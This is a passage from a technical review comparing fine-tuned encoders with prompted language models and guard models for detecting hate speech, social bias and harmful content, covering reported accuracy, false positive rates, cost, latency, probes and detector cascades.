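*Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for bias against demographic groups. The researchers combined 12 English datasets into a collection of 46,781 texts, including hate speech, stereotypes and assumptions about which gender does which job. A detector had to decide whether a text was biased and which of nine characteristics, such as race, religion or age, it targeted. About 25,000 texts were available for training and tuning. The researchers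 removed 3,657 test texts that closely resembled training texts, so that a classifier could not score well just by memorizing the training texts.

| Model | F1 | False positive rate | Biased texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned | 93.8 | 22.5% | 4.7% |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 92.0 | 32.8% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ten examples in the prompt | 88.8 | 55.7% | 4.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, ten examples in the prompt | 87.4 | 55.2% | 7.5% |
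| Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | 83.4 | 52.7% | 15.3% |

The F1 scores make the gap look small because about 70% of the texts were biased. A program that flagged everything would score about 82. Llama with ten examples missed almost the same share of biased texts as DeBERTa, but wrongly flagged more than twice as many acceptable ones.

Most of this advantage came from artificial sentences. On one part of WinoBias, whose sentences follow a fixed pattern linking occupations and pronouns, DeBERTa had an F1 of 92 and Llama 42. On BBQ, which is also built from templates, the scores were 95 and 74. But on HateXplain's social media posts, both models scored about 91, and on posts from Reddit, DeBERTa scored 85 and Llama 80. A classifier trained on part of a patterned dataset can learn the pattern and the designers' convention for what counts as bias, so the average probably overstates the benefit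 of fine-tuning for ordinary text.

### Better prompts

In *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2026) tested whether more careful prompts would close the gap between prompting and fine-tuning. They used ten datasets in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Bulgarian. Seven deal with fake news, extremely partisan news or political leaning, and three with harmful tweets about Covid-19. The training sets range from 645 to about 45,000 texts. The researchers fine-tuned several encoders, and both fine-tuned and prompted open generative models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

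A political scientist helped write one kind of prompt, the codebook. It defined the category, described typical style and language, and gave rules with clear and borderline examples. Another kind had the model reason step by step. For partisan news, for example, the model had to consider sentiment, rhetoric, framing and ideology before answering.

Fine-tuning a generative model beat prompting it in 28 of 33 cases. Fine-tuned encoders had the best result on six datasets and fine-tuned generative models on the other four, mainly those about fake news and political leaning. On the English Covid tweets, RoBERTa-large had a weighted F1 of 0.92, while the best prompted result that Maggini and colleagues report is 0.83. Weighted F1 averages the scores for the two classes in proportion to their size, so when most texts are harmless it can be high even if a classifier misses the harmful ones. A program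 that never flagged anything would score 0.77 on these tweets and 0.96 on the Bulgarian ones, only 3% of which were harmful, so the Bulgarian results are of very little use for comparing methods.

Codebooks usually worked better than step-by-step reasoning, except on fake news. The difference was sometimes small, as on full-length partisan articles, where the best scores were 0.81 with a codebook and 0.79 with reasoning. A codebook was the best kind of prompt on only three of the ten datasets, and for political leaning it generally made results worse. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two prompts told the model to look at different things. The models date from 2024 and had no special training in reasoning, though longer reasoning did not help gpt-oss-safeguard with familiar harms either.

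Adding examples had unpredictable effects. On the partisan articles, Llama's F1 was 0.75 with one random example per class, 0.62 with four and 0.59 with ten. More varied examples sometimes made results steadier but did not reliably improve them. Zhan and colleagues found that two or four random examples raised the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by less than four points at most, and sometimes lowered them.

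Examples work better when software picks labelled texts similar to the one under review. When Majumdar and colleagues gave five such examples to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, the share of texts for which it named exactly the right set of targets rose from 37% to 77%. Its false positive rate stayed at 77%, so the examples helped it name the target of a bias but not recognise acceptable text. The method does not save much labelling, because the examples came from the same large collection used to train the classifiers.

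### Labels from somewhere else

The fine-tuned models in these studies were trained and tested on texts from the same source. An operator with a new policy or a new kind of text may only have labels that somebody else collected. Edman and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3 model did much worse on datasets left out of its training. They also prompted GPT5-mini. The table gives average scores, mostly macro F1, over their 15 classification tasks, calculated from the published results.

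| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on all the datasets | 71.0 |
| GPT5-mini, prompted | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned without the dataset under test | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 52.4 |

The fully trained model was about 12 points ahead of GPT5-mini. That lead disappeared when the model was trained without labels from the dataset being tested, although it still had hundreds of thousands of labels from other datasets. GPT5-mini beat the fully trained model on three tasks. Its largest win was on HatEval's main task, deciding whether a tweet is hateful, where it scored 66.8 against 56.8.

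Zhan and colleagues tried the same thing with subreddits. Models trained on other communities correctly classified an average of 58% of comments in r/askscience, 64% in r/IAmA and 69% in r/movies. In each of the three, at least one of these models matched or beat the best prompted model, but a moderator would need labeled comments from the new community to find out which one to use. Similar written rules are little help in choosing, since the correlation between rule similarity and how well models transferred was significant in only two of 45 tests, about as many as chance would produce.

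The losses can be far worse with an ordinary encoder. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small encoder, on each of three hate-speech datasets. It reached a macro F1 of 0.80 to 0.82 on test texts from the dataset it was trained on. After training on MHS, a collection of comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, it scored only 0.43 on texts written to fool hate-speech detectors and 0.27 on HateCheck's short test sentences. The datasets differ in their definitions, sources and annotators, so it is impossible to tell which difference lowered the scores most.

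### The strongest models of 2026

Most published comparisons prompt models that are small or out of date. In October 2026, however, Paschalides and colleagues reported results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. They gave both models each dataset's definition of hate but no examples. The scores are macro F1 for classifying text as hateful or not hateful.

| Dataset | Training labels | DistilBERT, trained on the dataset | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
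|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic (texts written to fool detectors) | 28,070 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| MHS (social media comments) | 26,101 | 0.80–0.82 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| HateXplain (posts from Twitter and Gab) | 15,346 | 0.80–0.82 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| HateCheck (short test sentences) | none | – | 0.98 | 0.97 |

On Dynamic, GPT-6 Sol beat a classifier trained on 28,000 labelled examples by about nine points. On the two collections of real posts, the trained classifier still did better, by at least 11 points on MHS. DistilBERT is also a weak baseline, and a larger encoder would probably have done better on all three datasets DistilBERT was trained on.

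Paschalides et al. and Edman et al. both used the 1,924 test posts in HateXplain, so comparing their results gives a rough view of the change over time. The model has to classify each post as hateful, offensive or normal.

| Model | Macro F1 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT5-mini, prompted without a definition | 40.8 | Edman and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Sol, prompted with a definition | 60.4 | Paschalides and colleagues |
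| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 62.9 | Paschalides and colleagues |
| Word-frequency classifier, trained on the dataset | 63.9 | Paschalides and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 69.5 | Edman and colleagues |

The gap between the prompted model and the best fine-tuned one fell from 29 points to 9. Some of the improvement may come from the definition in GPT-6 Sol's prompt, and some from the comparison with GPT5-mini, a smaller model in its own generation. But GPT-6 Sol, one of the strongest models of late 2026, still scored below a classifier that only counts words and short strings of letters. Prompted models now outperform fine-tuned ones on some carefully constructed tests, but they still trail on crowd-labelled social media posts, though by less than before.

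A written definition does not always improve results. Paschalides and colleagues tested seven smaller models with and without each dataset's definition. In 28 comparisons, the definition significantly improved agreement with the labels eight times and significantly reduced it eight times. Splitting the definition into separate questions did not significantly help either GPT model, and it lowered Luna's score on MHS by 6.4 points. Asking about one rule at a time had helped with SafePyramid's long policies, but these definitions are much shorter, so there was less to simplify.

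Neither fine-tuning nor prompting is reliable on unfiltered traffic. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), annotators labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022, of which 0.29% were hateful on average across eight languages. Neither GPT-5.1, prompted without examples, nor existing trained classifiers combined high precision with high recall. The classifiers were still useful for ranking, since the 3.2% of tweets they scored highest included about half the hateful ones. At a prevalence of 0.29%, however, fewer than one in 20 of those high-scoring tweets would be hateful. The study used ready-made classifiers, so it does not measure how well classifiers trained on the same kind of labels would have performed.

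### Written and unwritten rules

Bucher and Martini distinguish explicit rules, which people write down, from implicit rules, which a program derives from labelled examples. This distinction explains much of the pattern. A prompted model can apply a rule only if the prompt states it or the model learned it in earlier training. A fine-tuned model can also learn habits that the annotators never described, if those habits appear often enough in the labels.

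Some rules missing from a prompt are easy to add once someone notices them. In one part of HatEval, annotators counted a tweet as targeted only if it attacked an individual, whereas other datasets also count attacks on groups. The prompt for GPT5-mini did not state this rule, and the model scored 35.0 on that part, compared with 80.0 for the fine-tuned model. Adding a sentence with the rule might have closed much of the gap.

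Other boundaries are hard to state because nobody has defined them. HateXplain does not define exactly where offensive language becomes hate speech, so Paschalides and colleagues borrowed a definition from an earlier dataset. GPT-6 Sol then labelled 42% of the offensive posts as hateful. The crowd workers' labelling habits set the actual boundary, and a classifier trained on 15,000 of their labels can approximate it.

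Moderators' habits work in much the same way. In r/changemyview, people debate an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The rules forbid misuse of the award, but only past decisions show that moderators often remove comments consisting of little more than a delta symbol. The fine-tuned models were trained on such removals and flagged similar comments. Their average accuracy was 91% in this subreddit but only 60% in r/AskReddit, where models trained on many of the other communities did better than r/AskReddit's own. Training on thousands of labels helps little if the decisions follow no pattern that a model can find in the text.

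An operator can also supply past decisions without fine-tuning. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, point out that institutions often interpret written rules through precedent. They tested two models, Jev and Laya, that choose from a fixed set of answers, and gave them the five most similar past cases for each new text. The cases generally improved Jev's judgements. They often changed how many texts Laya flagged without making it better at telling violations from acceptable content. *Case as Judge* classifies each text by a vote among similar past cases. For hate, it reports a precision of 88% and a recall of 90%, compared with 81% and 85% for fine-tuning and 51% and 56% for a prompt without examples. Past cases seem to contain information that the written policy lacks, though somebody still has to label them.

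Prompting works better when the policy is explicit and the labels follow it closely. HateCheck is an extreme case because each sentence was written to test a stated distinction, such as the difference between making a threat and quoting one to condemn it. Prompting is also safer for a new community or policy with no labels of its own, since a classifier trained on other data may fail badly.

Prompting can beat fine-tuning when labels are scarce. With 645 partisan articles for training, a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 model had an F1 of 0.68, while a codebook prompt reached 0.81. But RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on the same articles, reached 0.87. The number of labels at which fine-tuning overtakes prompting depends on the model and on how consistent the labels are.

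The two kinds of model also made different errors. On r/changemyview, the fine-tuned models flagged short, harmless replies too readily. One flagged "Very succinctly stated", a reply to a comment of more than 300 words, which none of the three prompted models flagged. The prompted models also caught rule-breaking comments about war, politics and gender that the fine-tuned ones missed. Zhan and colleagues suggest using prompted models for automatic removal, where false alarms do more harm, and fine-tuned ones for finding comments that a moderator should read.

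### How fair the comparisons are

Researchers usually put less effort into prompts than into training. Edman and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts were not optimised and contained no definitions or annotation guidelines. Better instructions can help a lot. LEDGER's learned rules, for example, raised a Gemini model's macro F1 on HateXplain by almost ten points. Maggini and colleagues refined their prompts by hand on the training data, and fine-tuning still performed better, but only against small models.

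The Reddit comparison also put the prompted models at a less obvious disadvantage. Zhan and colleagues downloaded the subreddits' rules for a study published in 2024, but the moderators' decisions dated from 2016 and 2017. If the download returned the current rules, the prompted models may have been applying rules that did not exist when the comments were removed. The fine-tuned models received the same rules but could learn the older practice from the labels. Moderators had also removed half the comments in the fine-tuned models' training sets, the same share as in the test set. The prompted models had no information about that share, and GPT-4o flagged only about 29% of comments. Because it answered only "True" or "False", there was no threshold to lower to make it flag more.

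Errors in the labels tend to favour fine-tuning. If annotators consistently mistake blunt language for hate, a classifier trained on their labels will repeat the mistake and be scored as correct, while a prompted model that follows the definition will be scored as wrong. For this reason, Paschalides and colleagues warn that agreeing with a dataset's labels is not the same as following its policy. An operator who wants to reproduce reviewers' decisions can rely on the scores, but one who wants to enforce a written policy should first check a sample of the cases where the model and the labels disagree.

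Test texts that a model has already seen can bias the comparison toward either method. Most of these datasets have been public for years, so the large models may have encountered the texts, and perhaps the labels, during their original training, which would make prompting look better than it is. The models that researchers fine-tune may have seen the texts as well. Near-copies shared between the training and test sets help only the fine-tuned classifier. Paschalides and colleagues removed 14.7% of Dynamic's training texts because they were copies or variants of texts in other parts of the dataset, and the prompted GPT models performed best on that dataset.

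Scores for a commercial model can also go out of date without warning. Between May and August 2024, GPT-4o's recall on the Reddit comments fell from 55.7% to 44.7%, while its precision rose from 73.6% to 76.3%. The newer version missed 2,166 comments that the older one had correctly flagged.

### From human posts to generated text

Nearly all this evidence concerns text that people wrote. The main exception is ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about demographic groups that Majumdar and colleagues included among their 12 datasets. On ToxiGen, the fine-tuned DeBERTa-v2-XL had an F1 of 82.8, and Llama 3.1 70B, given ten examples, had 82.2. Llama Guard 3, which had done badly on stereotypes, scored highest at 84.1. These differences are within the margin of error of nearly three points, so fine-tuning showed no clear advantage on this dataset. However, ToxiGen's statements came from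 an older GPT model, and only a small share of the training texts were machine-generated.

A classifier fine-tuned on human posts learns some patterns that don't occur in generated text. For example, a subreddit's moderators remove jokes, links and empty replies that a company's chatbot would seldom produce. A classifier trained on those decisions would be a poor choice for screening the chatbot, even if it performed well on Reddit. The clean, purpose-written sentences in Dynamic and HateCheck are probably closer to a chatbot's prose, and GPT-6 Sol did best on those.

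But companies also have unwritten rules, such as the ETS experts' objections to golf and Fahrenheit. A classifier could learn these preferences through fine-tuning on enough reviewed output, but some of the labels will go out of date whenever the company changes the model that writes the texts.

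## Computing cost and delay

For a company that screens a million generated texts a day, each extra tenth of a cent per text adds $1,000 to the daily cost. Delay matters mainly when someone is waiting. A test publisher can screen its items overnight, but a chatbot operator has to either hold each reply until the detector finishes or show it immediately and risk having to withdraw it.

### Counting operations

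Running tokens through a model once is called a forward pass. For each token, the model multiplies nearly every parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, which makes about two operations per parameter. This gives a rough estimate of the work behind one verdict:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

The tokens include the policy, the text and any output the model generates. The table shows the estimate for a 100-token text with a 200-million-parameter encoder and an 8-billion-parameter generative model.

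| Detector | Tokens | Operations | Multiple of the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, text only | 100 | 40 billion | 1 |
| Generative model, text only | 100 | 1.6 trillion | 40 |
| Generative model, 200-token policy | 300 | 4.8 trillion | 120 |
| Generative model, 1,000-token policy | 1,100 | 17.6 trillion | 440 |
| Generative model, 1,000-token policy and 300 tokens of written reasoning | 1,400 | 22.4 trillion | 560 |

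The generative model is 40 times as large as the encoder, and its input is 11 times as long because it includes the long policy, so it needs 440 times as much computation. The encoder doesn't need a policy in its input because it learned the rules during training. Generating a one-word verdict adds less than 0.1% to the computation needed to process the long policy and the text.

The estimate leaves out the comparisons a model makes between tokens. Their number grows with the square of the text's length, but they add little computation for texts this short. The estimate also overstates the work of small encoders, because a large share of their parameters are in a table of token vectors that the model looks up instead of multiplying. Some large models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those.

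### Why generated tokens are slow

The number of operations predicts computing cost better than it predicts delay. A graphics processor can work on all the tokens of a prompt at once, but a generative model has to produce its output tokens one at a time. Each output token needs its own forward pass, and each pass requires reading the model's weights from memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes, so a processor that reads 2,000 gigabytes a second needs at least 8 milliseconds to read them. The 300 tokens of reasoning in the table would take at least 2.4 seconds, although they add only 27% to the operations.

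A larger model can be faster than a smaller one if it generates fewer tokens. When Zaratiana and colleagues timed several guard models on one graphics processor, ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, took 85 milliseconds to classify a 64-token text, while Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion, took 426. ShieldGemma generates only "yes" or "no", while Qwen3Guard generates about a dozen tokens. With 1,024 tokens of text, ShieldGemma's time rose to 314 milliseconds and Qwen3Guard's only to 486, because generating the output still took up most of Qwen3Guard's time. GLiGuard, their own small encoder, took 26 milliseconds on the short text and 73 on the long one, which made it about 16 times as fast as Qwen3Guard on the short text and under 7 times as fast on the long one.

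Batching means processing several texts together, so that the processor reads the weights once for all of them. In the same tests, increasing the batch from one text to 16 raised GLiGuard's speed from 34 to 253 texts a second and Qwen3Guard's from 2.5 to 19. ShieldGemma gained much less, rising from 11 to 20, probably because the arithmetic for a model that size already kept the processor busy. A smaller Qwen3Guard stayed at about 2.3 texts a second for every batch size. The test software probably handled its texts one by one, so that result is weak evidence about the model. Batching suits overnight screening best, since in a live chatbot the first reply may have to wait for others to arrive.

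Prompt caching reduces the computation needed for a long policy. If every prompt begins with the same 1,000 tokens, the server can store the results of processing them and reuse those results for each new text. In the example above, the model would then process only the 100 new tokens, and the work would fall from 17.6 trillion operations to roughly 1.6 trillion. The policy has to come before the text, because the server can't reuse stored results for anything that follows a change in the prompt. Caching doesn't reduce the number of tokens the model writes. An operator who pays by the token pays less only as far as the supplier passes on the saving.

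### Encoders against GPT-4o and Claude

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared the accuracy, delay and price of three fine-tuned encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) and two prompted models (OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5). It used four datasets, none of which concerns harmful content. IMDB contains film reviews and SST-2 contains single sentences about films, all labelled positive or negative. AG News contains news articles on four topics, and DBPedia contains descriptions of 14 kinds of thing, such as companies, villages and albums.

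The encoders ran on a rented server with two virtual processor cores and no graphics processor. In the table, the delay is the median time from request to answer, and the price is based on list prices from 22 January 2026. The prompts contained no examples.

| Dataset | Model | Macro F1 | Delay | Price per million texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | DistilBERT | 92.7 | 0.23 s | $12 |
| | GPT-4o | 96.1 | 0.34 s | $843 |
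| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5 | 1.31 s | $1,175 |
| SST-2 | DistilBERT | 93.5 | 0.10 s | $5 |
| | GPT-4o | 87.0 | 0.38 s | $192 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.8 | 1.39 s | $327 |
| AG News | DistilBERT | 94.1 | 0.11 s | $6 |
| | GPT-4o | 87.9 | 0.41 s | $276 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4 | 1.43 s | $441 |
| DBPedia | DistilBERT | 99.4 | 0.13 s | $7 |
| | GPT-4o | 96.1 | 0.41 s | $463 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8 | 1.13 s | $752 |

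DistilBERT was the cheapest encoder on all four datasets, and the best of the other encoders was at most about two points more accurate. Prompting was more accurate than the encoders on IMDB and less accurate on the other three datasets, though Claude matched BERT on SST-2 when the prompt included two examples. The encoders had the large advantage of 25,000 to 560,000 labelled training texts per dataset, so the difference in cost between encoders and prompting is more likely to carry over to harmful content than the difference in accuracy.

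The prompted models cost between 37 and 107 times as much as DistilBERT. Adding examples to the prompt raised the cost further and did not always improve performance. On AG News, examples nearly tripled the price of using Claude, to $1,272 per million texts, while its F1 fell by almost a point.

The paper's abstract puts the encoders' delay one to two orders of magnitude below that of prompting, but GPT-4o took only 1.5 to 4 times as long as DistilBERT, and Claude took 6 to 14 times as long. On the long IMDB reviews, GPT-4o was faster than both BERT (0.48 seconds) and RoBERTa (0.62 seconds). The encoders would be much faster on a graphics processor, though at a different price.

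Some requests also take much longer than the median. On AG News, the slowest 1% of requests took more than 5.7 seconds for Claude with examples and more than about half a second for DistilBERT. An operator who calls a supplier's model during a live conversation needs a rule for verdicts that don't arrive in time, such as holding the reply back or letting it through unchecked.

Valdes Gonzalez also combined the three measurements into a single score:

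score = (F1 / price) × exp(−delay / τ)

A larger τ means more tolerance of delay. DistilBERT ranked first on every dataset for every τ tested, but this isn't a good reason to choose it for screening harmful text. Because the formula divides F1 by price, a cheap model can rank first with hardly any accuracy. At DistilBERT's price and speed on IMDB, a classifier with an F1 of 2 would outrank GPT-4o, which has an F1 of 96. An operator can avoid this by first setting the lowest acceptable recall and the highest acceptable false positive rate, then choosing the cheapest detector that meets both.

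The encoder prices also apply only if the server is always busy. At the study's rates, the server costs about $137 a month if it runs continuously, whether it handles 11 million reviews or none. Operators with little traffic can let it shut down between requests, but then the first text after each pause is delayed while the server starts.

### Guard models that reason

Written reasoning can make a guard model more accurate, but every token of it adds delay. Two groups have tried to keep this accuracy without the written reasoning. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) start from GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes nearly 300 tokens, including its verdict. They train a version called CoLaGuard in stages, each of which replaces one more step of the written reasoning with a hidden step. In a hidden step, the model blends its internal vector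 with a weighted average of the vectors for likely next words and uses the result as its next input, instead of choosing a word. The finished model takes six hidden steps and then writes its verdict.

*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method but lets the number of steps vary. After each step, the model estimates the probability that its reasoning is complete and stops once this exceeds 70% or after six steps. The 8-billion-parameter version takes 1.6 steps on average.

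The table covers only models with 8 billion parameters. Sai and colleagues report the time per query on one H100 graphics processor, while Liu and colleagues report the time per text when processing texts in batches of eight. The delays are therefore not comparable across the two columns.

| Model | Reasoning before the verdict | Delay, Sai and colleagues | Delay, Liu and colleagues | F1 on responses, Liu and colleagues |
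|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | Written | 4,408 ms | 792 ms | 81.0 |
| CoLaGuard | Hidden | 342 ms | 59 ms | 81.7 |
| REALGUARD | Hidden | – | 57 ms | 81.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | None | – | 64 ms | 81.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | None | 111 ms | 29 ms | 65.1 |

CoLaGuard was about 13 times as fast as GuardReasoner in both papers. Removing the written reasoning did not reduce accuracy on responses. Llama Guard 3 was faster still but far less accurate.

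Qwen3Guard complicates the case for reasoning because it had no reasoning step, yet was almost as accurate on responses as the models that reasoned (counting its "controversial" verdicts as unsafe). Differences in training data could explain much of the gap between Llama Guard 3 and the rest. In a cleaner test, Liu and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter starting model either with hidden reasoning or on the labels alone. Hidden reasoning raised the average F1 over three tasks from 83.0 to 85.0. The model trained on labels alone took 68 milliseconds, compared with REALGUARD's 57, even though it did less computation, so differences of around 10 milliseconds in these tests may not mean much.

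Reviewers can't read hidden reasoning, but REALGUARD can pass its internal vectors to a separate model of 1 billion parameters, which writes an explanation on request in about a quarter of a second. Other guard models, such as ThinkGuard, give their verdict first and then explain it. ThinkGuard took 38 milliseconds to give its verdict and another 1.5 seconds to explain it. An operator can therefore act on the verdict without waiting for the explanation, but the explanation comes too late to improve the verdict.

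These explanations can also be wrong. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a chatbot told a user that "digoxen" was not fatal. Digoxin is a heart medicine that can kill in overdose. REALGUARD classified the answer as harmless, and the explanation included praise for the answer's factual information.

### Reading the generating model's internal states

An operator who runs the generating model can check for problematic content without a second large model. The generating model already turns the conversation into internal vectors, and a small classifier, often called a probe, can use them as input. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a probe on vectors from Llama 3.1 8B. The probe has 12.6 million parameters, about 0.16% of Llama's size. It takes the 4,096 numbers that represent the last token in the final layer and outputs "harmful" or "harmless".

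They describe the saving with two formulas. With separate detectors for the prompt and the reply,

delay = prompt check + generation + reply check + network time

With a probe that runs alongside the generating model,

delay = the longer of generation and the probe's check

Khatri and colleagues' probe took less than a millisecond, while generation typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. The probe's F1 was 83.5 on one collection of conversations, compared with 81.9 for WildGuard. On another collection, the probe scored 82.7, WildGuard 84.4 and the best guard model 89.9. Khatri and colleagues took the guard models' scores from other papers, so small differences may come from the test conditions. They suggest that a probe could stop a harmful reply partway through, but report no test of this.

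Llorente-Saguer measured the delay in more detail. Scoring a prompt with a single direction in a model's internal vectors added 4 milliseconds when the model was already processing that prompt. Running a small model just to obtain the vectors took 26 milliseconds, and separate guard models took 50 to 90. The guard models ran on a faster graphics processor, so the real gap may be wider. But the single-direction method was less accurate than Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and the tests used only prompts, so they don't measure its accuracy on generated replies.

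The 4-millisecond figure applies only to operators who can read the generating model's internal vectors. Commercial services normally return only text and perhaps some token probabilities, so a customer would have to either ask the supplier to run the probe or pass the finished text through a small open model and probe that model, which would take closer to 26 milliseconds.

A probe trained on one version of a model may also work less well on another. Llorente-Saguer took a direction from the basic version of Google's Gemma 3, before its training as a chatbot, and applied it to the chatbot version. With false alarms limited to 1%, this direction caught only 18% of harmful prompts, while one taken from the chatbot version itself caught 75%. In three other model families, the same transfer lowered the detection rate by less than 8 percentage points. An operator should therefore test a probe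 again after any update to the generating model, and may have to retrain it. With this method, retraining needs only about 100 labelled examples per class.

### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

Over the life of a detector,

total cost = labels + training + (number of texts × price per text) + upkeep

Fine-tuning has higher costs at the start and a lower price per text. The volume at which the two methods cost the same is

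break-even volume = extra fixed cost of fine-tuning / (prompting price per text − fine-tuned price per text)

Computing time is usually a small part of the fixed cost. One pass through the training data took Valdes Gonzalez 2 to 53 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, and the first pass produced the best encoder every time. Training larger guard models takes more computing time. The 8-billion-parameter REALGUARD took about 120 processor-hours, or $360 at an assumed $3 an hour, excluding earlier experiments.

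Suppose a company wants to screen 100-token texts. To fine-tune an encoder, it buys 5,000 training labels at 40 cents each, within the range of crowd prices given earlier, and spends $20 on computing. It also spends $4,000 more on engineers' time than it would to write and test a prompt. Fine-tuning therefore adds $6,020 in fixed costs, excluding the labelled test set that both methods need. Running the encoder costs $10 per million texts, as it did for BERT on AG News. If the company prompts GPT-4o for a one-token verdict instead, it pays the January 2026 price of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

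| Prompted detector | Price per million texts | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| 200-token policy | $760 | 8.0 million texts |
| 1,000-token policy | $2,760 | 2.2 million texts |
| 1,000-token policy and 300 tokens of reasoning | $5,760 | 1.0 million texts |
| 200-token policy, model at a tenth of GPT-4o's price | $76 | 91 million texts |

Whether fine-tuning saves money over prompting depends far more on the volume of text and the choice of model than on the exact price of labels. A chatbot operator with a million replies a day and a 1,000-token policy would recover the cost of fine-tuning in just over two days. A test publisher with 20,000 texts a year would pay $55 a year for prompting and would never recover the cost of fine-tuning. If the publisher kept the encoder's server running all year, the server alone would cost about $1,650.

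As the last row shows, a calculation like this can quickly go out of date. GPT-4o is an old model, and an operator may have little reason to train an encoder if a much cheaper model follows the policy equally well. Prompt caching would also lower the prices in the table, especially for the long policy.

The example assumes that both detectors make the same errors, but a difference in their error rates may matter more than any of these prices. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends a minute on each flag, a false alarm costs 50 cents. Among a million mostly acceptable texts, one extra percentage point in the false positive rate adds about 10,000 false alarms, which cost about $5,000 to review. This is more than the computing cost of prompting GPT-4o with the 1,000-token policy. Combining a cheap detector with an expensive one can reduce the computing bill without accepting the cheap detector's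 errors on every text.

### Upkeep and dependence on suppliers

Policy changes can eliminate much of a fine-tuned classifier's cost advantage. Suppose each change requires 1,000 new labels ($400) and two days of an engineer's time ($1,600). Three changes a year would add $6,000. If the equivalent prompt edits cost almost nothing, the first year's break-even volume with the long policy would rise from 2.2 to 4.4 million texts. Prompt edits do cost something, though, because someone has to test each one.

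Prompted detectors also depend on a supplier's model. The supplier can raise its price, retire it or update it, as happened with GPT-4o during the Reddit study. When a supplier retires a model, the operator has to choose a replacement, rerun the test set and probably revise the prompt. Valdes Gonzalez counts this dependence as a reason to prefer encoders, since an operator can store each version of a fine-tuned model, reproduce old results and go back to an earlier version if an update performs worse.

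Ready-made classifiers carry the same risk when they run on a supplier's servers. Google is closing Perspective, which many of the hate-speech studies used for comparison. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until 31 December 2026, and its users will get no direct help moving to another one. A score of 0.7 from a different detector won't mean the same thing as 0.7 from Perspective, so each operator who switches will have to choose a new threshold on labelled texts and check the error rates again.

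A customer who fine-tunes a model through a supplier's service usually doesn't receive the new weights. If the supplier withdraws the model, the customer keeps the labels but has to train a classifier again somewhere else. An operator who fine-tunes a downloaded model can keep using it for years, but has to maintain the servers and install security updates.

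## Combining detectors: cascades and distillation

An operator who can't afford to run an accurate detector on every text can still run it on some. In a cascade, a cheaper detector scores every text and passes the suspicious ones to the accurate detector. In distillation, the accurate detector labels many texts in advance, and a small model trained on those labels does the screening.

### Cost and recall of a cascade

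If the cheap detector costs c₁ per text, the costly one costs c₂, and a share p of the texts reaches the costly one, then

expected cost per text = c₁ + p × c₂

When only the costly detector can flag a text, both detectors have to catch a problematic one, so

combined recall = r₁ × r₂

Here r₁ is the cheap detector's recall, and r₂ is the costly detector's recall on the problematic texts that reach it.

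Suppose the first detector in a cascade uses 1 unit of compute per text, and the second uses 100 units but runs on only 5% of the texts. The cascade then uses an average of 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per text, compared with 100 for running the second detector on every text. If the two recalls are 0.95 and 0.90, the combined recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.

Multiplying the two detectors' separately measured recalls gives only an estimate of the cascade's recall. If the second detector would catch 90% of all problematic texts on its own, the cascade's recall could be anywhere from 85% to 90%. It is 90% if the only problematic texts the first detector drops are ones the second would have missed. An operator can find the true figure by running both detectors on the same labelled texts.

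A cascade also reduces false alarms. In 10,000 texts of which 1% are problematic, the first detector in the example passes on 95 problematic texts and 405 acceptable ones. Those 405 look suspicious, so the second detector might wrongly flag 30% of them, or about 122, giving a precision of 41%. If the second detector ran alone with a false positive rate of 5%, its precision would be 15%, as in the earlier error-counting example.

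### Setting the cheap detector's threshold

The cheap detector doesn't make the final decision, so it can have a much lower threshold than a detector working alone. An operator can set the threshold in four steps:

1. Divide the combined recall needed by r₂. For a target of 0.85 and an r₂ of 0.90, the cheap detector needs a recall of at least 0.944.
2. Score a set of labelled problematic texts and choose the highest threshold that achieves this recall. With 200 such texts, the threshold can exclude the 11 with the lowest scores.
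3. Apply the threshold to a random sample of ordinary traffic to find p. This step needs no labels.
4. Calculate the cost. If it is too high, accept a lower recall or improve the cheap detector.

Gaining the last few points of recall can greatly increase the cost. If lowering the threshold raised r₁ from 0.95 to 0.99 but tripled p to 15%, the combined recall would rise to 0.891 and the cost would rise from 6 units to 16. The combined recall would reach 0.90 only if the first detector caught every problematic text.

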